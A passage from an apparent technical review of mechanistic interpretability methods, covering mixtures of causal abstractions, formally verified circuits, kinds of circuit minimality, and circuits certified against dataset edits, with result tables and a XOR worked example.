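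Their combined model assigns each input to one of several high-level models, such as one that has already added the first two numbers and one that has not. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial model that stores only the final answer. The trivial model always has a perfect IIA and explains nothing, so the researchers also report strength, the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

They tested this on a second task with 64 logical expressions. When they required an IIA of 100%, each high-level model alone covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage. A model could thus reach an IIA of 80% on the whole task while explaining at most half of the inputs exactly.

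Some of the gain comes from the extra freedom. The search assigns inputs using the same swaps that determine the score, and it counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. The resulting groups also may not follow any rule a person could state. Li and colleagues address this by training a classifier to predict a new input's group. If the classifier succeeds, the division isn't just a product of the sampled swaps.

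### Proofs for every input in a region

Sampling can always miss the inputs on which a circuit fails. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace it with a proof for infinitely many inputs at once. They take a set of images $x_j$ and allow every pixel to change slightly. For every image $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of some $x_j$, they require

$$\big\| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \big\| \le \delta$$

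Here $f_G$ is the network's output and $f_C$ is the circuit's output when the complement $\overline{C}$ is fixed at the values $\alpha$. To prove that these outputs never differ by more than $\delta$, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same image. A program called a verifier then either proves the bound or fails to. The researchers can also keep the image fixed and prove the same bound for every replacement value that some image in a continuous region would produce.

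They compared two versions of the same greedy search. One tests each removal on sampled inputs, and the other keeps a removal only if the verifier can prove the bound:

| Images | Circuit size, sampling | Sampled circuits that meet the bound everywhere | Circuit size, proof | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
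| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits broke the bound somewhere in the region. Circuits that stayed within the bound throughout the region needed only one to three more components. Similarly, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the bound for the whole range of replacement values.

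These are small image classifiers from verification benchmarks, and their circuits contain about 5 to 66 neurons or filters. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models. The proofs also cover only slight changes to particular images, so they don't show that a circuit for traffic signs works on a new photograph.

### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network with six nodes that store $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it always outputs $x_2$.

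| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | Node 1 |

Removing nodes 2 and 3 together leaves a faithful circuit, because both store $x_1$ and they cancel out. A researcher who removes nodes only one at a time would miss this, and the circuit of nodes 1, 2 and 3 would look minimal.

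A search that removes nodes one by one can stop at a circuit that isn't subset-minimal, meaning that some smaller subset of its nodes is also faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass always finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, which means that adding nodes to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores aren't monotonic, since adding an edge that pushes the model away from the right answer can lower them.

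The combined proof over inputs and replacement values is monotonic under two conditions. The region for the replacements must include the region for the inputs, and every mixture of activations from different inputs must also occur on some single input. The second condition is demanding, and the XOR network discussed earlier does not meet it because no input sets both nodes to 1.

To find the smallest faithful circuit, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of nodes whose removal breaks every circuit. A faithful circuit must contain at least one node from each blocking set. The smallest set of nodes that meets this condition gives a lower limit on circuit size, and in some runs the greedy search had already found a circuit of that size.

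### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Different samples of prompts from the same source often lead to different circuits. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee that certain components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a few examples. They delete each example at random with probability $p$, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the final circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of runs, exclude it if the search rejects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of runs, and otherwise make no claim about it.

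The guarantee works because the random deletions may remove every example that differs between two versions of the dataset. With $r$ differences, this happens with probability $p^r$, and the search then runs on identical data. The selection rate can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.95, a component selected in 95% of runs will still be selected in a majority of them, at least 54%, after five edits. This guarantee requires deleting most of the dataset in every run. With $p = 0.5$, the same threshold wouldn't guarantee a majority after even one edit.

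Anani and colleagues applied this to image models and to GPT-2 small, where they used EAP-IG for the search. Their language circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy. Protection against a few edits is much weaker than protection against rewording every prompt, which changed the circuits for subject-verb agreement almost completely.

### Certificates for wrong explanations

Asiaee separates estimating a quantity from deciding whether that quantity identifies the mechanism, and claims to solve only the first problem. Asiaee's betting method needed 125 swaps to certify that a perfect abstraction scores at least 95%. It would also need 125 swaps to certify this for the untrained Pythia models that score 100% with a non-linear alignment map.

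Proving that a circuit is correct doesn't rule out other explanations. In the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, 85 circuits are provably correct, because the search tested each one on all four possible inputs. These circuits still support thousands of incompatible accounts of what the neurons compute.
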